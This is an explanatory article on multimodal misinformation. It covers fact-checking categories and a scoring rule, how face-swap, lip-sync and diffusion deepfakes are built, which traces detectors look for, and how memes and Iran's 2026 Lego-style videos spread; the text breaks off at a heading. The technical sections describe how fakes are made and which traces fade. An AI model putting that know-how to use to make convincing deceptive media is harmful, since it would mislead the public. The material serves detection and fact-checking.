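# Multimodal misinformation: how deepfakes and memes spread false claims, and how to judge them

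## Deepfakes, memes and misused photographs: what is being judged

Multimodal misinformation is false or misleading content that conveys its meaning through more than one channel, such as a captioned photograph, a video with a voice track or a cartoon with text. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found visual misinformation in up to 80% of fact-checked claims.

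The oldest and easiest method is to post a real photograph with a false caption. Newer tools can produce a video of a politician announcing a policy that does not exist. In both cases, fact-checkers, platform moderators and researchers building detection software have to consider that the false part may be in the words, in the picture, or only in the combination of the two. *Multi-modal Misinformation Detection* (Abdali, Shaham and Krishnamachari, 2022) gives the example of a post with the text "vaccines do this" and a graphic picture of a dead person. The text asserts almost nothing and the picture may be real, but a viewer who takes them together concludes that a vaccine killed somebody.

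### The terms

Researchers use *misinformation* in two senses. In the narrower sense, the people who make and spread the content do not know that it is false. If they do know, it is *disinformation*. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction as broadly accepted among academics. In the wider sense, misinformation is any false or misleading content, and disinformation is the part that people spread knowingly. *Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN refugee agency uses the wider sense. The paper also counts any misleading content as misinformation, because that fits the computer science papers it reviews.

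The wider sense works better for judging posts, since a post rarely contains proof of what its author knew. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), which classifies misleading image posts on X (formerly Twitter), leaves intent out of its scheme because annotators cannot reliably infer it from the content. So a user who believes in a made-up £15 "clean water levy" and passes the story on spreads misinformation. Calling the story disinformation requires evidence that somebody in the chain knew there was no levy.

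A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity whose files Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed, has dealt with more than one AI-generated video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. A *face swap* is a deepfake that puts one person's face on another person's body and movements.

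An *out-of-context image* is a genuine picture presented with a false account of who or what it shows, or where or when it was taken. For example, a caption might claim that a photograph of last year's flood in one country was taken this morning in another. Making one requires no AI. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, call such images the most prevalent form of multimodal misinformation.

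A *meme* is an image, clip or phrase that people copy and alter, usually with short text and often as a joke. States and armed groups also use memes to sway opinion in a conflict, a practice known as memetic warfare. An ordinary example from the posts that Borenstein and colleagues collected is a cartoon of an iceberg melting into the ocean, which its maker presents as a science lesson for the "idiots" at a global warming conference. The user who posted it added only "Are you awake yet?"

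That post illustrates the three remaining terms. The *claim* is the checkable statement that a post makes through its words, picture and setting together. Here it is roughly that melting ice does not raise the sea, which readers have to infer because nobody wrote it down. The *stance* is whether the post supports, opposes or is neutral toward a named target. This one opposes the conference and the people at it. *Context* is what a judge needs beyond the item itself, such as the date, place, poster, thread, event and references that the audience shares. Here it includes some physics. Floating ice adds almost nothing to sea level when it melts, so the cartoon is roughly right about that. The users who corrected it added the missing fact that ice on land does raise the sea when it melts.

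The stance can change while the claim stays the same. If someone reposts the same cartoon with the words "look what my uncle sent me", the drawing is unchanged but the stance is reversed. The claim itself is also less fixed than the definition suggests, because different audiences draw different meanings from the same content. *From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* (2026) bases a detection framework on this point.

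### Two separate questions

Most people who doubt a picture ask whether it is fake, which is a question about how the file was made. The answer does not settle whether the claim made with it about the world is false, because real and fake pictures are both used to make true claims and false ones.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine media** | Verified pictures of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in US custody in January 2026, posted as news of his capture | A real screenshot reporting that app stores in Italy and some other countries had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, posted as proof of a ban on all Apple and Google devices |
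| **Synthetic media** | An AI-generated picture of Maduro under escort beside a plane, posted with the statement that the US is holding him | An AI-generated video of a British politician announcing a limit on how many flights people may take each year |

In the top-right and bottom-left cells the two questions have opposite answers. A perfect forensic detector (a program that estimates from the file alone whether someone generated or altered it) would pass the DeepSeek screenshot and flag the Maduro picture. Both results would be correct, but anyone who read them as verdicts on the statements would be wrong both times. Braun and colleagues write that such algorithms check for structural alteration, not whether the content is true. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) attributes most of the deception to how image and text are combined, whether the image is real or synthetic.

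The bottom-left cell is less clear-cut than it looks. Full Fact recognised the Maduro picture as AI-generated partly because he wore different clothes in the verified images. The caption's statement that the US was holding him was true, but many viewers will have taken the picture as a record of the moment, and as a record it is false. The verdict therefore depends on whether one is checking the caption or what viewers would infer from a realistic picture.

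Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues have a workable test for such cases. They call an item only narrowly inaccurate if an accurate version would leave people with essentially the same understanding. Of the 112 AI-related items they studied, 18 were narrowly inaccurate and 94 were substantively false or misleading. A made-up picture of a real arrest would plausibly count as narrowly inaccurate, but not if it also showed soldiers beating the prisoner when no beating had taken place.

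### Four questions and a scoring rule

Fact-checkers' own ratings tend to run these matters together. "Half true" or "three Pinocchios" does not tell a reader whether the trouble lay in the photograph, the date or the statistic. Rothermel and colleagues had to convert thousands of such ratings to a common form for VeriTaS, their collection of already checked claims for testing fact-checking software, and to do it they separated four questions:

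1. Authenticity: is the picture or video a genuine recording, or did someone fabricate it?
2. Contextualisation: does the post give the media its right context?
3. Veracity: is the statement true?
4. Context coverage: does the post leave out something so important that a true statement misleads?

The iceberg cartoon is close to a pure case of the fourth.

Each answer is a number from −1 (a confident no) to +1 (a confident yes), and 0 means that the evidence does not settle the matter. A score below −1/3 counts as a negative decision, a score above +1/3 as a positive one, and anything between them as "not enough information". On this scale, unlike with plain labels, mistaking a true claim for an uncertain one is a smaller error than mistaking it for a false one.

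A fifth score, which they call integrity, sums up whether the claim is acceptable as presented. It is the worst of the last three:

integrity = min(contextualisation, veracity, context coverage)

Suppose a genuine flood photograph is labelled with the wrong city. Authenticity might be +1 and contextualisation −1, which makes integrity −1. The assessment can stop there, because no later answer could raise that score. Now suppose a news site runs an AI-generated picture of Maduro's capture, clearly labels it as such, and correctly states that he is in custody. Authenticity is −1. If the other three scores are +1, +1 and +2/3, integrity is the lowest of them, +2/3, and the claim is acceptable. Taking the minimum is sensibly stricter than taking an average, because an average could let a true sentence make up for a false date on the photograph above it.

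The formula deliberately leaves out authenticity, and this is the most important feature of the scheme. A post with a wrong caption gets no credit for using a genuine photograph, and using a synthetic one does not count against a post that is open about it. Fabrication still counts through the second question: a deepfake passed off as a recording has the wrong context, so the claim fails. Rothermel and colleagues relied on this separation when they needed more true claims for their collection. They had language models rewrite the text of false claims until it was accurate, which moved thousands of items from unacceptable to acceptable with no change to the images.

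Authenticity is also left out for a practical reason. It is hard to determine, so a verdict that depended on it would be open to more dispute. Rothermel and colleagues compared their automated labels with the judgments of human annotators, sorting both into negative, uncertain and positive. The two agreed in 72.8% of cases on authenticity, compared with 97.5% on integrity. Some cases are hard because people can disagree about what counts as genuine. An unaltered film of a staged scene is a genuine recording of actors, and a screenshot of a fabricated image is, by their definition, a genuine screenshot.

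The rule handles satire and stock pictures poorly. It usually rates satire as unacceptable because the scheme doesn't record that the author was joking, a problem Rothermel and colleagues list for future work. If an image only loosely illustrates the text, the correct answer on contextualisation is "not enough information", a score near 0. Read strictly, taking the minimum score would then pull a true post down to the middle of the scale because of a decorative photograph. This would not be rare, since decorative images were among the most common kinds in the posts that Borenstein and colleagues classified.

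### How much of it is AI-generated

Among the checked claims that Rothermel and colleagues gathered, the share of AI-generated media rose steadily and passed 25% by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of untouched media fell. Other counts of fact-checks also show a rise. At Full Fact, items with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of all fact-checks between January 2025 and March 2026; the same count made a year earlier would have given 8%. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases and called it almost certain in another 13. The European Digital Media Observatory, which tallies fact-checks across Europe, reports lower shares. EDMO (2025) counted 210 items with AI-generated content among 1,722 fact-checks in October 2025, about 12%, and EDMO (2026) counted 252 among 1,605 that December, about 16%. These shares may be lower than Rothermel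 and colleagues' figure partly because their study dropped every claim whose original post they could not recover, which reduced its total.

These numbers come from claims that fact-checkers chose to check, so they don't measure the share of AI fakes in all posts, or even in all false posts. Full Fact looks for claims that touch on public debate, could hurt people, have spread widely or make good teaching examples, along with posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. It does not publish every investigation that ends without a clear answer. Accurate posts are also rare in fact-checks, and only about 0.4% of those behind VeriTaS concern a claim that turned out to be acceptable as presented. It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the AI share. Striking new fakes make good teaching examples, which would raise it, but fake audio is difficult to prove and cases that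 nobody can prove tend to go unpublished, which would lower it.

Another sample comes from X's Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts, and a note appears publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used software to sort about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts from January 2021 to January 2026. Among the images, 60.2% were genuine pictures in a misleading context, 23.3% were edits and 16.3% were AI-generated. For videos the figures were 75.6%, 9.3% and 12.8%. A hand check of 600 items agreed with the software between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the category. Volunteers choose what to annotate, so this sample isn't random either. Because the period begins before good image generators were widely available, the AI figures probably understate the share in recent months, when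 that category was growing fastest.

"Genuine but misleading" is a broad category. Borenstein and colleagues divided it further in a study of about 27,000 posts from the same platform. The largest group was images that give a slanted version of the truth, such as a chart or headline that the poster exaggerates. Images from the wrong place, time or event were a separate, smaller group. The categories are hard to apply consistently. Two expert annotators chose the same broad category for only 65% of 100 posts. Still, in both studies of Community Notes, most of the misleading posts did not depend on AI-generated media.

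Anyone who asks only whether an item is fake will therefore miss most of the problem. It helps to know first how people make fakes and how false items spread, because the method of making a fake determines what traces there are to find. The next step is to read the item and settle what it claims and which side it takes, since until then nobody can say what a test of the file would prove. After the test, the judge checks where the picture came from and whether the caption fits it, and considers how much of this work a program can do by reading words and picture together. The claim then has to be checked against outside evidence. The last step is to choose a response, which depends on how fakes affect people's beliefs and how much of that effect a correction can undo.

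## How a face swap is made and what traces it leaves

A face swap replaces the face of the person in the original video (A) with the face of another person (B). *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) divides the process into three stages: finding the face in each frame, producing the new face, and blending it into the original picture. Methods for producing the new face have changed several times since 2017. Blending has changed much less, and most of the evidence used to detect face swaps has come from that stage.

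### One encoder, two decoders

At the end of 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, as Mirsky and Lee recount in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). The technique behind them combines two kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. The maker trains one encoder, E, on both people and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. Training adjusts all three networks to make this error as small as possible:

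error = average of ‖a − D_A(E(a))‖ + average of ‖b − D_B(E(b))‖

Here a is any picture of A's face, b is any picture of B's, and ‖…‖ measures how far two pictures differ. Each decoder only has to rebuild its own person, and nothing in the formula asks for a swap. The swap comes afterwards, when the maker sends a picture of A through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder:

swapped face = D_B(E(a))

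This works because the code is much smaller than the picture, so the encoder cannot pass everything on. A's decoder only ever rebuilds A, so it can store the shape of A's nose itself, and the code doesn't need to include it. The decoder can get whatever changes from frame to frame, such as an open mouth or a tilted head, only from the code. The same is true for B. Since one encoder serves both people, it tends to produce similar numbers for a half-open mouth, whoever's mouth it is. If A is shouting, E(a) amounts to "mouth wide open, brows down, head to the left". B's decoder can only draw B, so it turns this code into a picture of B shouting.

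*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) calls this account heuristic, which is fair, since the formula does not force the code to separate expression from identity. B's decoder has trained only on codes from B's own pictures. If A turns further than B does anywhere in the training footage, the decoder has no examples of that angle, and the face is likely to blur or slip. Large head turns also disrupt face tracking. When Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built *FaceForensics++*, a collection of manipulated videos that many detectors train on, they had to choose people who nearly faced the camera, because tracking errors occurred when heads turned more than 45 degrees or objects were in front of the face.

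The method also takes a lot of work. The maker has to train it again for each pair of people, and the survey *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) says training usually requires hundreds or thousands of frames of the person concerned.

### Pasting the face back

The decoder produces only a cropped face, which the maker then has to set into A's frame. For each pixel:

result = M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

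M is the mask, which is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the border, so that no hard line shows. Suppose a pixel has brightness 180 in the new face and 140 in the original frame. The result is 180 in the middle of the cheek, where M is 1, 140 in the background, where M is 0, and 160 where M is 0.5 on the border.

A gradual border can fool the eye and still be detectable. Each camera and each round of compression leaves a fine pattern of noise that is fairly even across an untouched picture. The new face has a different history, because a decoder produced it and software then resized and rotated it to fit. The noise therefore changes where the mask does. *Face X-ray* turns this into a map of the blending edge:

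edge = 4 × M × (1 − M)

The map's value is 0 wherever a pixel comes wholly from one source, and it peaks at 1 where the two sources mix equally. The map shows a ring around a swapped face and is blank for an untouched photograph. A checker has only the finished picture, not the mask, so a program has to estimate the map. The paper's program can learn to do this from blends of two real photographs, without any deepfakes.

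Lighting can also give away a swap at this stage. Makers usually adjust the colour of the new face to match the frame before they blend it. This can correct the average skin tone but cannot move shadows. If the light came from the left in B's pictures but comes from the right in A's video, the shading on the nose may point the wrong way.

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, compared how strongly current detectors respond to these two traces, the seam and the mismatched lighting. They cut the faces out of 178 real videos, brightened them and pasted them back into the same frames, without using AI. When the pasted face had a sharp edge, a 10% change in brightness let a leading detector pick out the altered videos almost perfectly. When the edge was blurred, the same result took a change of about 60%. The edge is evidently the stronger cue, at least for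 software. A seam is evidence that somebody pasted something, but it doesn't prove that AI made the face. Every face in this test came from a camera, and ordinary retouching can leave a seam too.

### Swaps from a single photograph

Later designs don't need separate training for each pair of faces. They use a face recognition network to turn a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image so that similar images get similar lists. Two photographs of the same person get similar lists even if the pose and light differ. The generator produces a face by combining the embedding from one photograph of B with the expression, pose and setting from A's frame.

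Many of these systems are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2024) describes two further demands in training. The output must stay close to A's frame, and its embedding must match B's. A common measure of the mismatch is

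identity error = 1 − cos(embedding of the new face, embedding of B's photograph)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

A face swap has to change the person's identity while keeping the original pose and expression, and these goals conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, point out that a program that returned the original frame unchanged would preserve pose and expression perfectly but fail completely on identity. They tested 14 methods on videos of 1,291 people and used face recognition to check whether each swapped face matched the right source person. The best method succeeded in about 97% of cases, and two methods succeeded in fewer than 16%. Another strong method's success rate fell from 93% to 84% when the two videos differed in pose, lighting or expression. Visible faults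 included seams at the edge of the face, mismatched skin tones, distorted mouths and traces of the original person's appearance.

Most of these methods process each video frame separately, so small errors differ from one frame to the next and the viewer sees flicker. *VFace* (2026) lists two related faults in such swaps: identity drift, in which the face gradually stops looking like the same person, and expressions that are inconsistent over time. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) finds flicker and jitter worst in long sequences, so a checker with a few seconds of video may miss them. In 100-frame clips, many methods kept the face about 98% consistent by Li and colleagues' measure.

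### Swaps with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many current image and video generators use, learn to remove noise. In one common version, training mixes a clean picture with random noise:

noisy picture = (1 − s) × clean picture + s × noise

The noise level s runs from 0 to 1, and the model learns the direction from the noisy picture back to the clean one. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps, guided by B's face and A's movements. All of this usually happens in a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

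Some diffusion swaps blank out A's face and have the model fill the hole. This loses fine detail, such as make-up or the exact lighting, because the model no longer has the original face. Newer ones keep A's face as a reference, which preserves the detail but also preserves A's identity, which competes with B's.

The standard training error barely penalises a face-swap model for getting the identity wrong. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 64 real videos and swapped in faces that ranged from the same person to very different people. Across that range, the identity score moved by more than 0.75, but the training error moved by less than 0.05. A slight blur that left the person recognisable produced a larger error, around 0.15. When the team removed the identity term from their own system's training, the output's similarity to the intended person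 fell from 0.57 to 0.24. A face that looks like a mixture of two people is therefore a plausible trace of a model trained mainly on the standard error.

The new methods have improved most on flicker, because a video diffusion model processes many frames together. Luo and colleagues report stable swaps in videos of up to ten minutes, at about 20 frames a second, which is fast enough for a live stream. The average identity score was 0.577 on their short videos and 0.576 on the long ones, so identity hardly drifted. Results for lighting and pose are more mixed. Another recent diffusion method in the comparison produced faces that resembled B more closely (0.73), but it had about twice the lighting error and visibly altered the head pose. The team was testing its own system against rivals, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

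The system still blends in the swapped face with a soft mask, but it does this in a compressed version of the image, before the decoder produces the pixels. This plausibly leaves a fainter seam than pasting one picture onto another.

### Patterns in the frequencies

Any picture is a sum of coarse patterns (low frequencies), such as the gradual shading of a wall, and fine ones (high frequencies), such as the weave of a jacket. Generators typically build a picture on a small grid and enlarge it, which leaves a faint pattern that repeats at fixed intervals. It is invisible to the eye but appears as bright peaks in a frequency plot. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) gives the typical intervals as 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The peaks come from the generator's enlarging steps in a GAN and from the final decoder in a diffusion model.

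Researchers disagree about how far this trace has faded. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that newer generators have largely suppressed it and that averaged plots of diffusion images lack the clusters typical of GANs. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* finds strong peaks in every generator it examined, but only after removing each picture's visible content to leave the residual noise. Both results may be right, because averaging unfiltered pictures can easily hide a faint regular pattern.

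Generated images also carry coarser traces. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) partly turned real photographs into noise, then used a diffusion model to reconstruct them. The copies looked the same as the originals, but a detector rated a copy more strongly as fake the closer the photograph had been taken to noise. Most of the evidence lay in the low and middle frequencies, which helps checkers because social media platforms resize and compress pictures, damaging the finest patterns first.

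A frequency pattern shows that a file went through a generator's decoder, not that anybody invented the scene. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* notes that a genuine photograph picks up similar patterns when someone passes it through a generator's encoder and decoder, although this hardly changes its content.

### Lip-sync, reenactment and fully generated video

A face swap changes who appears in a video. Other techniques keep the person and change what they say or do, or generate the whole scene. People call all of them deepfakes, but they leave different traces.

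| Type | What the maker produces | What can stay genuine | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | A new face on the performer | Body, movements, setting | Edge around the face, mismatched light or skin tone, flicker, drifting identity |
| Reenactment | New expressions or head movements, copied from another person | The person's appearance, the setting | Movements that do not suit the person, sometimes an edge |
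| Lip-sync | New mouth movements to fit a soundtrack | Nearly everything except the mouth | Lips out of time with the sound, an edge near the mouth, lips and head that do not move together |
| Talking head | A speaking portrait from one photograph and a voice | The photograph | Odd movement over time, poor match of face and voice |
| Fully generated video | Every pixel | Nothing | Frequency patterns, events or objects that do not hold together |

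Frequency patterns can appear in any row, since all of these techniques now commonly use generators. Whether reenactment leaves a seam depends on the method. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* treats reenactment as leaving an authentic frame with nothing pasted in, but Rössler and colleagues describe a well-known method that blends the altered face over the original video.

The obvious way to check a lip-synced video is by timing, because the lips have to close for a "p", "b" or "m". Early fakes often missed these closures. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent diffusion methods match lips to sound much better and have removed most of the jitter around the mouth. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) warns that rough timing checks become less sensitive once software has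 corrected the match between lips and sound.

She and her colleagues propose a trace that current methods still leave. When people speak, their heads make small movements in time with the rhythm of the speech. Lip-sync software that works from sound typically fits the lips to the audio but keeps the head pose from the source frame or generates it separately, so the head movements don't match the speech. In an analysis of facial muscles, the team found erratic peaks in the chin-raising movement of these fakes. Fakes that copy their motion from another person's video showed weaker facial activity than real speech. This trace is newer than the timing check, and nobody knows how long it will last, since a generator that modelled lips and head together would presumably reduce it.

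Fully generated video has no blending edge, because there is no original frame to paste a face into. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) found that the best earlier face detectors did far worse on such videos than on blended ones. However, the decoder still leaves traces. The team trained a new detector partly on real frames passed through a single decoder, and it recognised fakes from many other generators. If one model makes the sound and the picture together, the lips match the voice, so checking their timing reveals little.

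It is not clear which technique recent political clips use most. She and colleagues write that lip-sync is increasingly common in disinformation and fraud, but they give no count, and their recent example is a $25 million fraud in which criminals impersonated a company executive. The shares that Full Fact and EDMO report are for AI-generated content as a whole. Many political fakes make a politician appear to say something they never said, and lip-sync can do that with real footage of the politician in a suitable setting. A face swap needs a performer who resembles the politician, and Mirsky and Lee say people have used this method to spread political opinions. Text-to-video models need neither footage nor a performer. Recent clips are therefore probably a mixture, with face swaps a smaller part of it than everyday use of the word "deepfake" suggests.

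The maker of a single clip may generate a scene, add a chosen face, fit the lips to a cloned voice and then edit the result. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that each step can weaken or replace the traces of the one before. The 2022 video in which Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to order a surrender, one of the best-known political fakes, had a static body and mismatched pixelation around the neck, according to Donnelly and Wilson in *Malinformation, Deepfakes, and Cyber Warfare*. Such obvious faults are good evidence of a fake, but their absence is only weak evidence that a video is real, since a fully generated video has no seam at the neck.

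## How deepfakes and memes spread false claims in war and elections

Propaganda can reach a huge audience without looking real. In spring 2026, cartoons with Lego-style figures were some of the most widely watched propaganda in the war between Iran and the United States. They are an example of memetic warfare, which military writers have discussed since the 1990s. In the same war, an Iranian newspaper used an old trick, posting a doctored satellite picture as proof of a successful strike.

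### The idea of memetic warfare

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for any piece of culture, such as a tune, a slogan or a belief, that passes from one brain to another. He was drawing on evolution. People copy ideas imperfectly, so versions differ, and the versions that people remember and repeat outlast the others. *Exploring the Utility of Memes for U.S. Government Influence Campaigns* (Zakem, McBride and Hammerberg, 2018) quotes his later remark that the internet meme is a hijacking of this idea, because people alter such memes on purpose, whereas he had imagined random change. Deliberate change interests propagandists because it means an army can perhaps design a meme that strangers will pass on without being paid.

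The phrase "memetic warfare" dates back at least to a short 1996 paper. In 2005 Michael Prosser, then a major in the US Marine Corps, proposed a Meme Warfare Center in a student paper for the Marines' School of Advanced Warfighting. The center would advise a commander on what memes to create and how to spread them, and would analyse enemy, friendly and civilian populations. According to VICE's *Is America Prepared for Meme Warfare?* (2017), Prosser wanted to defeat hostile ideologies and win over undecided civilians. In 2006 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned a four-year study of memetics. Its leader, Robert Finkelstein, first had to ask whether the field could explain or predict anything. The Strategist's *Seizing the memes of advantage in the Ukraine war and beyond* attributes the plan for a meme warfare centre to NATO, apparently confusing it with Prosser's.

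The best-known call for Western governments to adopt memetic warfare came from Jeff Giesea, an American political organiser whom VICE linked to the alt-right. In *It's Time to Embrace Memetic Warfare*, published in a NATO-affiliated journal, Giesea (2015) defined it as "competition over narrative, ideas, and social control in a social-media battlefield". The Islamic State was then recruiting thousands of foreigners online, and he thought official replies to it were timid and stale. He argued that memes were cheap and that Russia and the Islamic State were already using them. He also found it odd that NATO members had legal and moral frameworks for killing people with bombs but not for ridiculing them on social media.

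In 2015 a Russian outlet published a faked photograph of the US ambassador, John Tefft, at an opposition rally in Moscow. The embassy replied that Tefft had spent the day at home but could be anywhere thanks to Photoshop, and it posted pictures of him in absurd places, including the moon. That year Japanese Twitter users also edited an Islamic State hostage photograph, replacing the killer's knife with a banana. In both cases the joke took some of the force out of an image an opponent had already published, so neither shows that a government can start a meme and steer it.

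John Robb, a former US Air Force pilot who writes about terrorism, told VICE that he had never seen an effective military meme programme. He thinks the most effective manipulation causes disruption, which suits outsiders but is of little use to a power that wants stability. Critics often cite the US State Department's campaign against Islamic State propaganda, "Think Again Turn Away", as a warning. Rita Katz, who runs a group that monitors jihadists, said it was ineffective and gave them a stage for their arguments. Zakem and colleagues add that a meme can go viral on another continent within 20 minutes and have a different effect there. They interviewed marketing specialists, officials and one professional internet troll, and concluded that a popular meme is not necessarily persuasive. They still recommended using memes, but only as part of a wider campaign.

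Giesea himself raised some of the ethical objections. One of his test cases was a hashtag calling the Islamic State gay, and he asked whether spreading homophobic jokes was justifiable if it weakened the group. His article also opens with a half-joking list of tactics that includes harassing the families of the group's funders. A government that adopted the whole programme would be doing things it condemns in others.

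Memes have since become common in conflicts. *Memetic warfare explained* (Munk, 2026) describes their use by both sides in the Ukraine war and by the US government in its messaging about Greenland. One successful group, NAFO, is a loose network of pro-Ukrainian volunteers who mob Russian officials online and raise money for Ukraine's defence. Iran's 2026 campaign supports half of the critics' case. It did well as the weaker side in a war, but a government ran the campaign, with embassies as its main outlets on X. *Defence Strategic Communications*, the journal that published Giesea's article, carried a piece in 2026 on Lego and how states should communicate.

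### Looking like evidence, passing as a joke

A deepfake exploits trust that somebody else has earned. A fake clip of a film star telling viewers how to vote relies on the star's fame and on the assumption that a video of somebody talking is a real recording. Adding a broadcaster's logo exploits the broadcaster's reputation too. A faked satellite picture relies on the belief that pictures from orbit are neutral measurements, and few readers know what a particular base should look like. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, makes this point in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, warning that AI-made satellite images can make official accounts look independently confirmed.

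A deepfake does not have to be very good to mislead people. In the same article, Alexios Mantzarlis, a founder of several fact-checking organisations, says that AI content misleads people most when it appears beside real material. Many viewers could spot the fake if they stopped to look, but they are scrolling and take away a quick impression. However, a deepfake's claim rests on the recording, so showing that the recording is fake removes the claim's support.

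A meme can work without being genuine. Zakem and colleagues explain how with "Success Kid", a 2007 photograph of a baby clenching his fist. After somebody put him on a purple background, users settled on a pattern for the captions, so anybody who knew it could read a new version at a glance. Most of the meaning is already in the picture and the reader's memory, so the maker has to supply only a few words. New Strategy Center's *ConTrolling the Russian Information Warfare Efforts* (2026) calls this "symbolic compression". This compression also makes memes very easy to alter, since a new caption can point an old picture at a new target. Memes lose accuracy because a message that people must grasp in a second has no room for evidence or exceptions.

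A joke also protects its maker. In spring 2026, when Donald Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe replied on X, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa said the key was under the flowerpot, for friends only. The embassy in Bulgaria added that "Epstein's friends need keys", referring to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Readers will understand this as an accusation against Trump, but the embassy has not made a claim that a fact-checker could rate, and it can say it was joking if anyone objects.

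The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks influence operations, found pro-Iranian accounts with names such as "Kim Jong Un Parody". ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) suggests that the label "parody" probably helped these accounts avoid removal under X's rule against impersonation.

Jessica Brandt, who used to lead the US intelligence community's work on foreign influence, concludes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard* that "you can't fact-check a joke". Detection software and warning labels are meant to expose deception, and an openly artificial cartoon doesn't deceive anyone about its origin. She is right that the cartoon itself can't be fact-checked, but many jokes also imply factual claims that a checker can test once someone has put them into words.

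### The Lego videos, from first post to news coverage

Explosive Media, an outlet based in Tehran, opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts in June 2025. It posted one-minute videos in Farsi with human presenters, but few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week into the new war, it switched to English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures. These details come from *Explosive Media*, an investigation by RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for tracking foreign influence operations.

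Russian and Iranian state outlets, including RT, gave the first Lego-style video its initial boost on X within 12 hours of its release. Explosive Media then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and several other platforms, so its other accounts would stay up if one platform suspended it.

On X, ISD identified two networks of about 20 coordinated accounts each, which it named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. Verified4War shared Lego-style clips that had first gained attention through Iranian state media, although ISD does not say whether the first video was among them. The operators of these networks buy blue check marks, rename the accounts to resemble news outlets or military units, and have them repost one another. In the first month of the war, 82% of the reposts by BRICS4CLICKS accounts and 91% of those by Verified4War accounts came from within their own network. The burst of reposts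 makes a post look popular to people, and the software that ranks posts presumably counts it as popular too.

The recommendation system then shows the posts to strangers. ISD's analysts first found both networks in X's "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user. The BRICS4CLICKS accounts had just under a million followers in total but averaged 27.6 million views a day, which followers alone are unlikely to explain. Accounts with more than 50,000 followers also shared or replied to the network's posts over 2,000 times. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Reuters Institute that no platform now lets people find content only through the accounts they follow, and that this kind of conflict could not exist without algorithms.

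News media brought the videos to another audience. GB News, a British channel, put one of the Lego-style videos on its TikTok account, where it did very well even though text on the clip called it propaganda and credited Iranian state TV. Coverage by the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times* added to the spread, according to RRM Canada. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst of Iran's military, concludes in The Washington Institute's *How Tehran Turned America's Political Culture into a Weapon* that news coverage and unaffiliated users carried the videos much further than official accounts did. The makers also made use of criticism. In July, after the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismissed the "stupid LEGO videos", they released another one within hours, with him in it.

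RRM Canada estimates that the videos reached at least 83 million in March 2026. It calls the figure "users" in one place and "views" in another, although one person can account for several views. It also puts the likely total at 200 million users, apparently to allow for copies that platforms had removed, but that estimate is much less certain. About 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. This supports Nadimi's conclusion, though an account's location does not show who runs it.

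None of these figures measures belief. A view means only that a post or video appeared on a screen, whether the viewer agreed, laughed or scrolled past. Separate evidence addresses whether such items change minds.

RRM Canada's case for linking Explosive Media to the Iranian state rests mainly on one man. A presenter in more than 20 of the outlet's Farsi videos strongly resembles a named collaborator on a Lego-style video from March. That collaborator worked on the social media team for the 2024 presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, the supreme leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025 he appeared on Jalili's Telegram channel and directed its followers to Explosive Media. The outlet first presented itself as independent, but a spokesperson later told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. RRM Canada's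 summary first says that it has "directly linked" the operation to the state, then that the outlet is "likely linked" to Jalili. The second wording fits the evidence better, because there is a good case for a connection with a senior official's media team, but it doesn't show who ordered the videos.

### The war with Iran

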